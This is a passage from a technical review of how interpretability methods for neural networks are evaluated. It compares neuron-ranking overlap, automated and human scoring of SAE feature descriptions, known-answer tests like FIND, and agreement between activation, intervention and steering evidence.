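| Probeless | Difference in average activation between words with and without the label | 0.269 |
| LCA | Weights of a linear classifier that combines the Lasso and Ridge penalties | 0.258 |
| Lasso | Weights of a linear classifier with a penalty that sets most weights to zero | 0.240 |
| Ridge | Weights of a linear classifier with a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons | 0.177 |
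| IoU | Match between the words that activate the neuron strongly and the words with the label | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | Adds one neuron at a time to a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations | 0.086 |
| Random | None | 0.021 |

Probeless ranked first in nearly every layer of all three models. But an overlap of 0.269 means that two lists of 50 neurons share about 21, so even Probeless typically shared less than half of its list with another method. Fan and colleagues' claim that methods share over 60% of their top neurons holds only for the pairs with the most overlap: Probeless and LCA (66%), and LCA and Lasso (64%). Ridge never overlapped with another method by more than 29%. Probeless and IoU overlapped by at most 30%, although both work directly from activations.

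Methods can also score well in a vote because they are alike. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that methods with nearly identical rankings could form a "lobby" that outvotes a better method. Three of their six methods are linear classifiers that differ only in the penalty, and LCA includes Lasso's penalty, so the agreement between those two is unsurprising. The agreement between Probeless and LCA is more impressive because Probeless trains no classifier, although both methods are designed to find neurons whose values separate the same two groups of words.

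Fan and colleagues demonstrated the vote by assessing a new method, MeanSelect, and took its high score as a reason for confidence. MeanSelect divides Probeless's difference by the neuron's range of activation, and it agreed with Probeless more than with any other method. Because MeanSelect is so similar to Probeless, which won the vote, it would probably score well even if Probeless were wrong. A method can also score poorly without being wrong, because if several neurons carry the same information, two methods may choose different ones and both be right.

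### How much overlap chance produces

If two methods each picked $n$ neurons at random from $N$, their lists would share $n^2/N$ neurons on average, and three lists would share $n^3/N^2$. With lists of 100 out of 768, two would share about 13 neurons and three about 1.7. One MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, so two lists of 100 would share about 3.3 and three about 0.1.

The same overlap can therefore be much further above chance in one layer than in another. The standard deviation of the chance overlap is about 3.1 neurons in the smaller layer and 1.7 in the larger one. Sharing 20 neurons would be roughly two standard deviations above chance in the smaller layer and more than nine in the larger one.

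Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking neurons (Probeless, Gaussian and a linear classifier), and in all 156 cases the three lists had more neurons in common than expected by chance. They also compared lists across languages. Probeless's lists of the top 100 neurons for grammatical number (singular or plural) in Spanish and French had 70 neurons in common. The sentences were different in each language, so a quirk of one dataset can't explain this overlap.

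Part of the overlap might arise because Probeless doesn't adjust for how widely a neuron's activation varies, so a neuron whose activation varies a lot could rank high for many properties. A baseline of random lists doesn't account for this. It would be fairer to compare the overlap for the same property with the overlap for unrelated properties.

### Neurons that encode a concept and neurons the model uses

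Two methods could agree perfectly on which neurons encode a property and still be wrong about which ones the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov separate these claims. A classifier may be able to read tense from neurons that later layers ignore. To find out which neurons matter to the model, they moved the top-ranked neurons from their usual values for one label $z$ towards their usual values for another, $z'$:

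$$h'_i = h_i + \alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\big)$$

Here $q_i(z)$ is neuron $i$'s average on words with label $z$, and $\alpha_i$ is larger for higher-ranked neurons. If the neurons encode only tense, changing them should turn "makes" into "made", not "prepared". The researchers therefore counted how often the model produced the right word with the wrong value of the property.

The type of intervention made a large difference. Moving the values of 50 neurons that Probeless selected for Spanish gender in layer 2 caused errors in 49% of predictions, and in 37% the model gave the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero caused errors in 1% and changed no genders. Zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 usually had no effect on the output.

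Probeless usually did best in the moving test, although it trailed in the classifier test. Using 80 neurons, it changed the property in 40% of predictions for Spanish singular and plural in layer 12. The linear classifier's ranking reached 23% with 150 neurons, and the Gaussian ranking reached 16% with 140. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to find the neurons that the model uses. In a second model, XLM-R, the linear classifier's ranking did about as well as Probeless.

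Two quite different tests, the intervention and Fan and colleagues' vote, both put Probeless first, but the intervention favours it. The intervention moves each neuron by the difference between its two averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference, so its top neurons get the largest push by design. Zeroing doesn't favour Probeless in this way, and it showed no clear difference between the rankings. Moving every neuron by the same fraction of its own range would better test whether Probeless finds the right neurons or only the ones that the intervention moves furthest.

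### Scores for the same description

Tests of written descriptions can also disagree. Paulo and colleagues scored 800 descriptions of SAE features in Gemma 2 9B using simulation, detection, fuzzing and two tests that take less compute. Embedding scoring uses a small embedding model to measure whether the description is closer in meaning to active passages than to inactive ones. Surprisal scoring measures whether the description helps a language model predict active passages more than inactive ones. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores.

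| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.73 | | | |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | | |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Simulation and fuzzing test individual tokens, while embedding, surprisal and detection test whole passages. Scores from tests of the same kind agree fairly well, but they mostly agree much less with scores from the other kind, except in the case of detection and fuzzing. If the scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that two tests rank a random pair of descriptions in the same order about 78% of the time. For detection and simulation, whose correlation is 0.44, this would fall to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

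The individual disagreements are often easy to explain. One description covered verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could see that a marked "is" fitted, but only 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains such a verb. Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked address is easy, but for simulation the scorer also had to predict which parts of the address activate the feature. A description of "plus" and similar connecting words scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding, because sentences that contain "plus" have no topic in common. In these cases the pattern of scores is more useful than their average, because it shows what is wrong with the description or the test.

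The correlations probably overstate how well the tests would agree on separate samples. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, did the simulation, detection and fuzzing, so a description that it misread could lose points on all three. If the tests also used the same passages, a lucky draw would raise every score at once. With separate draws, random variation puts a ceiling on the correlation between two scores:

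$$r_{\text{observed}} \le \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of each score's variation that come from lasting differences between features. Van der Ben and colleagues put these at 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing when they changed only which examples were drawn for Pythia-160M. The ceiling would then be about 0.25, far below the 0.73 that Paulo and colleagues found. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature, which should make each score more reliable than that, so the true figure probably lies in between.

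Some researchers now present several scores together. *DECODE* (2026) gives each feature of Gemma-2-9B three descriptions from different explainers, with three scores for each description, and adds a measure of consensus among the explainers. This makes disagreements easier to find, but the nine scores aren't independent, because they all concern the same feature's recorded activations.

### People as judges

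How well automated scores agree with human judgements depends on what people are asked to judge. Paulo and colleagues asked people how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, on a scale from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". Average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection, 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding. Fuzzing may have come first because it also tests whether a description fits particular tokens. The scale has no option for a description that fits a passage where the component is inactive, so these ratings can't show whether a description is too broad.

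Human and model scores agree more when people and models do the same task. Paulo and Belrose note this about their odd-one-out test, in which the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.85. This correlation shows that a language model can replace a person on this test, but not that the test measures the right thing.

Liu and colleagues asked two researchers to judge the plausibility of explanations that connect a feature's input and output. The two worked separately on 40 SAE features and saw neither the automated scores nor each other's ratings. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865 and were within one point of each other for 92.5% of the features. They agreed less often about how a feature's input and output meanings relate, choosing the same label for 70%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

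$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

With observed agreement $p_o = 0.70$ and the reported kappa of 0.576, chance agreement is about 29%. The automated score led to the same pass-or-fail decision as one researcher's ratings for 38 of the 40 features, and as the other's for 37. This is strong agreement about plausibility, as Liu and colleagues describe it. Both researchers read the same selected descriptions, so they could both have found a false one convincing.

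In *SAEExplainer*, human annotators read a description of a feature and two texts of similar meaning, then choose the text that activates the feature. Only one does, so the score counts correct choices rather than the annotators' opinions of the description. Three annotators each judged 50 features. They chose correctly for an average of 43.67 features (87%) with the new method's descriptions and 31.67 with those from Activation Oracles, a rival method, where guessing would average 25. Because the two texts are similar in meaning, this test is harder than picking an activating text out of random ones.

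### Crowd workers and image neurons

Crowd workers in *Beyond Top Activations* marked which images contained the concept named in a neuron's description, rather than judging the description as a whole. The researchers then correlated these labels with the neuron's activations. They sampled informative images more often, weighted the results to correct for this, and combined several workers' answers using Bayes' rule. The study compared five methods of describing neurons on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16.

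The crowd workers agreed only weakly. Their kappa, in a version for several raters, was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the other classifier. When three of the researchers labelled images for ten neurons with known concepts, their kappa was 0.77, compared with about 0.40 for crowd workers in the same test. Much of the disagreement therefore came from careless or mistaken labelling. Some came from the descriptions, because one method sometimes answered "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody can reliably match to images.

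Despite the noise, human and automated evaluation ranked the methods similarly, which the study presents as evidence that automated scoring with SigLIP is reliable. The methods' correlations with the neurons were generally lower in the human study, which is consistent with the errors in the labels. But the two evaluations weren't fully independent, because a version of SigLIP produced the automated scores, helped choose the images that people saw, and could also supply the starting probabilities for Bayes' rule. The top-ranked method, which explains a neuron as a weighted concept, also used SigLIP to find that concept.

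The size of the winner's lead depended on these starting probabilities. With SigLIP supplying them for ViT-B-16, the winner's average correlation was 0.245 and the runner-up's, from CLIP-Dissect, was 0.157. When every image started with the same probability, the averages were 0.102 and 0.093, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winner still came first for both classifiers without SigLIP's probabilities.

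SigLIP can still be useful despite its involvement. On neurons with known concepts, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron. With roughly 100 to 1,000 human ratings, combining them with SigLIP worked best, and with more than that, human ratings alone did better. However, checking SigLIP itself requires enough human ratings to do without it.

### Five medical experts

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that represent whole medical questions and passages, to explain why a search system retrieves a particular text. Five medical experts read a feature's description and a passage, then rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active. The described feature was active in half of the 30 passages. The experts' averaged ratings correlated at 0.81 with whether the feature was active, and they classified 27 passages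 correctly, with three misses and no false alarms.

The researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 that had scored best in the automated test, so the result shows that people can use the best descriptions, but not how well they can use a typical one. For comparison, a language model's predictions for one of the SAEs had an average correlation of 0.44 with activity on texts from the same medical collection, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other collections. Those averages cover a much wider range of features, so they don't show that the experts were better than the model.

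The accuracy is also imprecise because it comes from only 30 passages, which gives a 95% interval from about 74% to 97%. The study used only one passage per feature on average, so it didn't test whether a given description separates active from inactive passages. In the automated version of the task, a text counted as active only if the feature was among its 20 strongest, although up to 64 features could be active at once. If the experts' passages were chosen by the same rule, they excluded weaker activations, which are usually harder to predict. Averaging five ratings also removes some individual error, so a single expert would probably have had a lower correlation.

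### Functions with a known answer

Researchers don't need a vote when they test methods on components whose function they already know. Several studies use the output neurons of image classifiers, for which the class name is the right answer. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) instead built more than 2,000 artificial functions. The method under test chooses inputs, receives the outputs and has to describe the function.

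About half of the functions take numbers and nearly all the rest take strings of letters. Some have added noise, and some behave differently in one range. Others imitate components of a language model more closely. For these, Vicuna-13B, a language model from 2023, follows a hidden instruction such as to judge whether a word is related to plants. The function's output is the probability the model gives to "yes" as opposed to "no":

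$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

Across 140 concepts, $s$ averaged 0.85 for words that people had associated with the concept and 0.08 for words associated with other concepts. Another 60 functions imitate a polysemantic neuron by responding to either of two concepts, such as winter sports or plants. Another group returns facts with exceptions. For example, one function gives a country's capital but returns "undefined" for countries in Asia.

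For functions on numbers and strings, a method can write a program, which *FIND* tests against the true function. To grade a verbal description, *FIND* gives a language model three input-output pairs, only one of which comes from the function, and asks which pair matches the description. For a country-to-capital function, the wrong pairs might be "Germany, Europe" and "ruby, red". These are easy to rule out, so a description that omits an exception for Asian countries would usually pass. *FIND* therefore also asks methods to report any part of the input range where the function behaves differently.

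The best method, an agent that chose its own experiments, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Language models tended to describe a function's overall behaviour but miss local details, such as an exception in one region. The models are from 2023, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current agents, but agents tested since then have also given descriptions that were too broad.

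*FIND*'s functions resemble real components in being opaque, noisy and sometimes polysemantic. More importantly, they are easier to describe, because each one follows from a short instruction or formula. A short correct description therefore always exists, which may not be true of many real components. A word-based function also responds to a single word, while a component in a language model responds to a token in its context and may mean different things at different strengths. Failure on such simple functions is strong evidence against a method, but success wouldn't show that it can describe real neurons. Because the correct answer is known, the test can expose an error that every judge shares.

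### When agreement is evidence

Explainers, scorers and human judges can all agree on a description that is too broad if they rely on the same incomplete evidence. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Three explainers could all describe it as "the word 'stop'", because its top examples mark only that word. That description would score well against random inactive passages, and people shown the top examples would also approve it.

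A simple model shows why adding judges doesn't help. Let judge $j$ give a description the score

$$x_j = t + s + e_j$$

where $t$ is the score it deserves, $s$ is an error common to all the judges, and $e_j$ is the judge's own error. If these are independent, with variances $T$, $S$ and $E$, then

$$\text{corr}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{T+S}{T+S+E}, \qquad \text{corr}(\bar x_n, t) = \sqrt{\frac{T}{T+S+E/n}}$$

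The first formula gives the agreement between two judges, and the second gives the accuracy of the average of $n$ judges. The table compares two cases with the same agreement.

| Variances | Agreement between two judges | Accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of five judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared error ($T=2$, $S=0$, $E=1$) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Shared error ($T=1$, $S=1$, $E=1$) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

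Accuracy in the second case can't rise above 0.71, however many judges there are, because averaging removes their individual errors but not the error they share. No measure of agreement can distinguish the two cases.

In Bouchacourt and Brison's experiments, scorers agreed with one another more than with the facts. Three small language models predicted from the same descriptions which texts would activate a feature. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.49 to 0.83 with each other, depending on the pair of models and the collection of texts. One model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.44 with whether the features were active. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because a yes-or-no outcome lowers the second somewhat, but the gap is what one would expect if the models understood the descriptions in the same way and the descriptions were only partly right. The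 models also agreed more when they read a description than when they read raw examples (0.17 to 0.56), since a clear description makes scorers more consistent even if it is wrong.

Test materials can also lead scorers to make the same errors. Chen found that the number of marked tokens was almost enough to identify the correct answers in Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, so any scorers that used this cue would have agreed with one another without reading a description. Using models from different developers as explainer and scorer removes errors caused by a model's preference for its own wording, but it doesn't remove this cue.

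Meng and colleagues trained a model to describe features from decoder vectors. Its descriptions often agreed with Neuronpedia's, but this agreement isn't fully independent evidence, because the model learned from such descriptions and could have picked up their tendencies, including being too broad.

Agreement is stronger evidence for a description when the judges would probably have disagreed if it were wrong. For the "stop" feature, the test must therefore include passages such as "we can stop here", where the feature does not activate. If two scorers both approve "the word 'stop'" on random passages, the second approval adds almost no evidence. A shared mistake is much less likely if both use the longer description to correctly sort a mixture of "don't stop", "won't stop" and "we can stop here". For the same reason, agreement is stronger evidence when descriptions are written from separate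 collections of text, and when people predict a hidden activation instead of rating how good a description sounds.

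## Whether activation evidence and causal evidence agree

Recorded activations and interventions come from different experiments, so they are less likely to share a mistake than two scorers who read the same passages. A description is therefore better supported if it predicts both when a component fires and what happens when researchers change it. The two kinds of evidence often don't match. Sometimes one of the claims is wrong, but other times both are right because one describes what activates the component and the other describes its effect, as with the feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes the word "war".

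When activation evidence and causal evidence disagree, researchers can retest each claim with its own kind of evidence, using new texts for a claim about what activates the component and a different intervention for a claim about its effect. If both claims hold up, the component responds to one thing and promotes another. If either fails, the disagreement was due to an error. Few studies run both retests, but most report enough to show which explanation of the disagreement is more likely.

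### GPT-4's descriptions under both tests

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons against both activation and causal evidence. For the activation tests, which came first, they randomly selected 300 neurons from the approximately 1,700 they counted whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings that activate each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the description.

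The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired (recall). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. One neuron, which GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The researchers counted any activation above zero as firing. Weak activations often come from looser matches, so a higher threshold might have improved recall.

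For the causal test, they used interchanges on tasks that the model always gets right, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". With $s$ for the prompt that supplies the activations and $b$ for the prompt that receives them, the swap succeeds if the model gives the answer to $s$:

$$\text{answer}\big(b,\ \text{do}(a = a(s))\big) = \text{answer}(s)$$

The tasks concerned numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which account for about 27% of GPT-4's descriptions. For each concept, the researchers ranked the neurons in three ways: by the scores of GPT-4's descriptions, by how closely each neuron's activation followed the concept's tokens in the test prompts, and at random. They then swapped the top 1% of neurons, the top 6%, and so on up to the whole layer.

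Neurons whose activations correlated most with the concept's tokens had by far the largest causal effect. Neurons chosen from GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as random ones, except on numerical expressions, where they had more effect than random neurons but still far less than the token-correlated ones. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest token correlation accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour on any task.

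The token-correlation baseline is also activation evidence, and it found the neurons that mattered, so this result is not a conflict between activation evidence and causal evidence. The problem was GPT-4's descriptions, which their precision and recall had already shown to be unreliable. The baseline did have an advantage, because it used activations from the test prompts themselves. GPT-4's ranking also has little basis once it runs out of neurons whose descriptions mention the concept, and for time expressions these make up only 0.3% of the total.

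The swap also tests a stronger claim than most descriptions make. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron described as responding to years. If the model processes "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is", it should answer 2001. Suppose the neuron activates at 5 on every year and 0 on everything else. "Years" would be a perfect description of what activates it, but the swap would replace 5 with 5, and the model would still answer 2024. To pass, the neuron would have to encode which year it is. The method also allows a swap with a prompt that has "college" in place of the year, which is a better test of whether the model uses the neuron to recognise years.

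Later work suggests that fairly small groups of neurons can control a behaviour if researchers choose them well. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement. They chose the neurons without descriptions, using gradients to estimate each one's influence on the output. The model and task were different, so this doesn't overturn the 2023 result, but it suggests that the choice of neurons was a large part of the problem.

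### An input score and an output score

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both sides for SAE features, using 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (2,600 and 4,200 in total). Both of their scores start from a feature's vocabulary projection. Let $\ell$ be the 20 tokens that the projection ranks highest, and let $T$ be the set of tokens on which the feature fires most strongly in 20 to 100 texts. The input score is the share of these tokens that also appear in the projection:

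$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplified the feature strongly. They then took the token in $\ell$ that the model ranked highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and compared its value with and without steering:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

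Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token with a reasonable chance of being chosen. In practice, the output score is the increase in that token's probability.

In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, output scores tended to be high and input scores near zero, and in between both were low. For example, a feature in layer 8 of one model, whose projection consists of variants of "Primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced "her hair a mess, but her hair was hers".

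Features with high output scores were better for steering. Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5–0.6 tokens from the feature's projection. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to 1.1–1.4, while random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. This test is partly circular, because the output score picks features that make their projected tokens more likely, and the test counts those tokens. Depth alone does not explain the improvement, because selecting by output score also improved on the average of about 0.8 for unselected features from the later layers.

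AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. A language model rates whether the steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The score combines these three ratings and ranges from 0 to 2. The table gives results for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
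| SAE features, unfiltered, in the new study | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered features scored about three times as high as the published SAE results. But the new study's unfiltered run also scored higher than those results, possibly because it used different instructions or because the judge's ratings varied. Compared with that run, filtering improved scores by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features scored poorly, so the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than the other methods were tested on.

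### Do high scores on both sides really rarely coincide?

Arad and colleagues report that few features have high values for both scores. The input score measures whether a feature's trigger appears among the tokens that the feature projects to, not how clear the trigger is. The finding therefore doesn't show that features are seldom both easy to understand from their inputs and useful for changing outputs.

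A feature might always fire on "San" and promote "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". If "San" isn't among its top 20 projected tokens, its input score is 0. If steering raised the probability of "Francisco" by 0.6, its output score would be about 0.6. The feature would then count as a pure output feature, even though a single word describes what activates it. A model that predicts the next token should have many features like this, since most words aren't followed by themselves. Few features would therefore score high on both, even if every feature had an obvious trigger and effect.

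The five features that the study presents as having high input and output scores fit this account. One has an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Its projection is mostly variants of "contact" but also includes "lenses", and steering made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Others went from the trigger "long" to "term" and from "mission" to "statement". These features resemble the "San" feature, except that their top 20 tokens happen to include both the trigger and the word that follows it. Arad and colleagues also noticed that features with higher input scores tended to produce words that often occur next to their top projected token, although they had only 100–200 word pairs per model for this analysis.

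The output score can miss effects in a similar way. At a high steering strength, the "Primary" feature made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". At a medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" with "teacher who was responsible for teaching her son" instead of "woman in the distance". The study labels the medium-strength text as showing no steering effect. One text is weak evidence, but one would expect a feature that suggests primary schools to lead to a mention of a teacher. The later layers, which a projection skips, may turn "primary" into "school".

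The scores do show that the words that activate a feature are seldom the words it promotes. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that input and output meanings usually differ, even among features with clear triggers and clear effects. So most of the mismatch between the two scores reflects a real difference between what activates a feature and what it does. Anyone who wants to steer a model should still choose features by their effects.

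### Whole dictionaries

Another way to look for agreement is to compare entire SAEs. For *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an interpretability score from SAEBench's detection test and an AxBench steering score based on 100 features, then checked whether the more interpretable SAE of each pair also steered better. Kendall's $\tau$ summarises the answer:

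$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across all 4,005 pairs of the 90 SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Excluding ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, where $\tau$ was 0.54. It was slightly negative for the two least sparse groups, but each group contained only 15 SAEs and neither value was clearly different from zero.

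Wang and colleagues then selected features that noticeably changed how confident the model was in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. The $\tau$ between interpretability and this improvement was −0.07 (interval −0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears among the features that steer best.

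That doesn't follow, because they compared interpretability with the percentage gain and not with the steering score after selection. With $g_0$ and $g_1$ for the scores before and after selection, the gain is

$$L = \frac{g_1 - g_0}{g_0}$$

An SAE that starts with a high score can stay ahead and still have a smaller percentage gain, as the study's averages show. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-3B steered better than those for Gemma-2-2B both before selection (0.171 compared with 0.133) and after it (0.399 compared with 0.328), but their average improved by 133%, compared with 147% for Gemma's. If interpretable SAEs tend to start higher, as the first result suggests, dividing by the starting score lowers the correlation between interpretability and gain. Selection also involved trying several subsets of features and keeping the best one for each SAE, so the gains partly reflect chance.

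The value of −0.07 therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection. The same data could be used to test whether it predicts steering after selection. Both comparisons are between SAEs, not individual features. One SAE could have a higher average than another on both scores even if, within each SAE, the features with the clearest triggers were the worst for steering.

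### Features chosen for what activates them

*SAEScientist-Bench* comes closer to testing individual features. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, an AI agent searches more than 131,000 SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-IT and submits the one that best represents the concept. The agent can write texts and see which features they activate, but it can't steer the model. The benchmark then tests the submitted feature on new texts and by steering, which shows how well a feature chosen from activation evidence alone does on both tests.

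The separation score rescales the AUC for telling texts with the concept from texts without it. The steering score compares the judge's ratings of the concept's strength, from 0 to 4, for the steered text ($R_f$), the unsteered text ($R_0$) and the text steered in a random direction ($R_r$):

$$\text{separation} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUC} - 1), \qquad \text{steering} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{R_f - \max(R_0, R_r)}{4}\right)$$

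Among the agents, Kimi K3 had the best separation score, 92.9, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96. Grok 4.6 had the best steering score, 31.5, or about 1.3 points on the judge's scale. Features chosen by human experts scored 98.9 on separation and 57.8 on steering. The best agents came close to the experts on separation but reached only about half of their steering score. The experts' features show that a feature can score well on both tests, but some of them came from public collections of features for steering, which gave the experts an advantage on the steering test.

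Agents that did better on the separation test usually did better on the steering test too, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the ten agents' average scores. This may only reflect how capable each agent is, but it doesn't suggest that the two kinds of evidence conflict.

The benchmark's detailed example, a search for a Portuguese feature, shows even closer agreement.

| Feature chosen by | Separation | Steering |
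|---|---|---|
| Human experts, and also Kimi K3 | 100 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 submitted its feature even though its own experiment had found the feature more active on an English sentence (4.50) than on a Portuguese one (3.81). Three other agents chose features that were inactive on some Portuguese sentences and active on English ones, and these also failed to steer the model. None of these features separated the two languages well, so the case does not support the argument *SAEScientist-Bench* draws from it, that features can separate texts well and still have no causal influence. The agents were more confident than their evidence justified, and a better set of test sentences would have exposed the mistake without any steering.

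More surprisingly, GPT-5.6 Sol's feature steered the model as well as the experts' feature did, even though it was only weakly active on Portuguese. So many other features were more active that it scored 4 out of a possible 200 for prominence, compared with 100 for the experts' feature. At least in this example, how selectively a feature fired on a concept was a good guide to its effect, but how strongly it fired was not.

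Selectivity isn't always a good guide to how strongly a feature steers, though. For property listings, two agents rejected a feature that sometimes fired on other kinds of advertisement and chose a more selective one. Kimi K3 accepted the less selective feature, which steered more strongly but also broke the model's output more often (in 52.5% of texts, compared with 32.5%). A feature for advertisements in general might well be better at making a model write one, although some of its extra strength may come with a loss of coherence.

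### Features that do the most damage when removed

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* seems to show that the features that matter most to a model are harder to describe than the rest. If activation evidence and causal evidence agreed, one might expect them to be at least as easy to describe. In the paper, Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each feature to zero, then compared detection scores for the 100 features that raised it most and 100 random ones in each of eight models. The first two columns of figures in the table give the AUC for ordinary SAEs, with one language model writing the descriptions and another scoring them.

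| Model | Most damaging | Random | Most damaging, corrected SAE | Random, corrected SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 | 0.753 | 0.727 | 0.757 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.566 | 0.723 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.568 | 0.812 | 0.757 | 0.799 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 | 0.789 | 0.722 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.742 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 | 0.832 | 0.760 | 0.806 |
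| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761 | 0.833 | 0.768 | 0.801 |

In the first five models, descriptions of the most damaging features did little better than chance, while descriptions of random features did reasonably well. When the two language models swapped roles, the gap was smaller but still there.

The cause turned out to be an artefact of the SAEs. On a few tokens, language models produce enormous values known as massive activations. As a result, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variation in the internal state. An SAE can rebuild this direction from several features that each point only partly along it. Suppose that $u$ is the dominant direction, $w$ is a direction at right angles to it, and two features point along

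$$d_1 = \frac{u + w}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d_2 = \frac{u - w}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If both features have activation $a$, their $w$ parts cancel and their sum is $\sqrt{2}\,a\,u$. Removing the first feature halves the part along $u$ and leaves $-a\,w/\sqrt{2}$. Because $a$ is enormous, this leftover does a lot of damage, although neither feature represents anything in particular. Delisle and Tan tested this idea in four models and found that removing only the part perpendicular to the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

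These features are also less stable than random ones. When the researchers trained another SAE on GPT-2 from a different random start, 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no counterpart in it, compared with about 27 of a random 50. They then trained SAEs on internal states without the dominant direction and added that direction back afterwards. This closed most of the gap in the five affected models (last two columns of the table). Across all eight models, the most damaging features in the corrected SAEs were still 0.04 harder to describe than random ones on average, or 0.02 when the language models swapped roles. With only one SAE per condition in each model, a difference this small could be due to chance.

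So the mismatch in the five models came from an error in interpreting the causal evidence. Low detection scores had correctly indicated that the features had no clear meaning. The ablations accurately measured the harm from removing the features, but that harm didn't show that the model used them for anything.

A second intervention showed the same problem. Delisle and Tan chose five of the 50 most damaging features and copied their activations between sentences to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking, but it worked in 31.9% of cases once they excluded features that pointed even slightly along the dominant direction. The rate rose from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2 and to 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but stayed at about 65% in Gemma-2-2B, which was never badly affected. Two kinds of causal evidence can therefore disagree, and a large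 effect on the average loss is poor evidence of an effect on the behaviour being studied.

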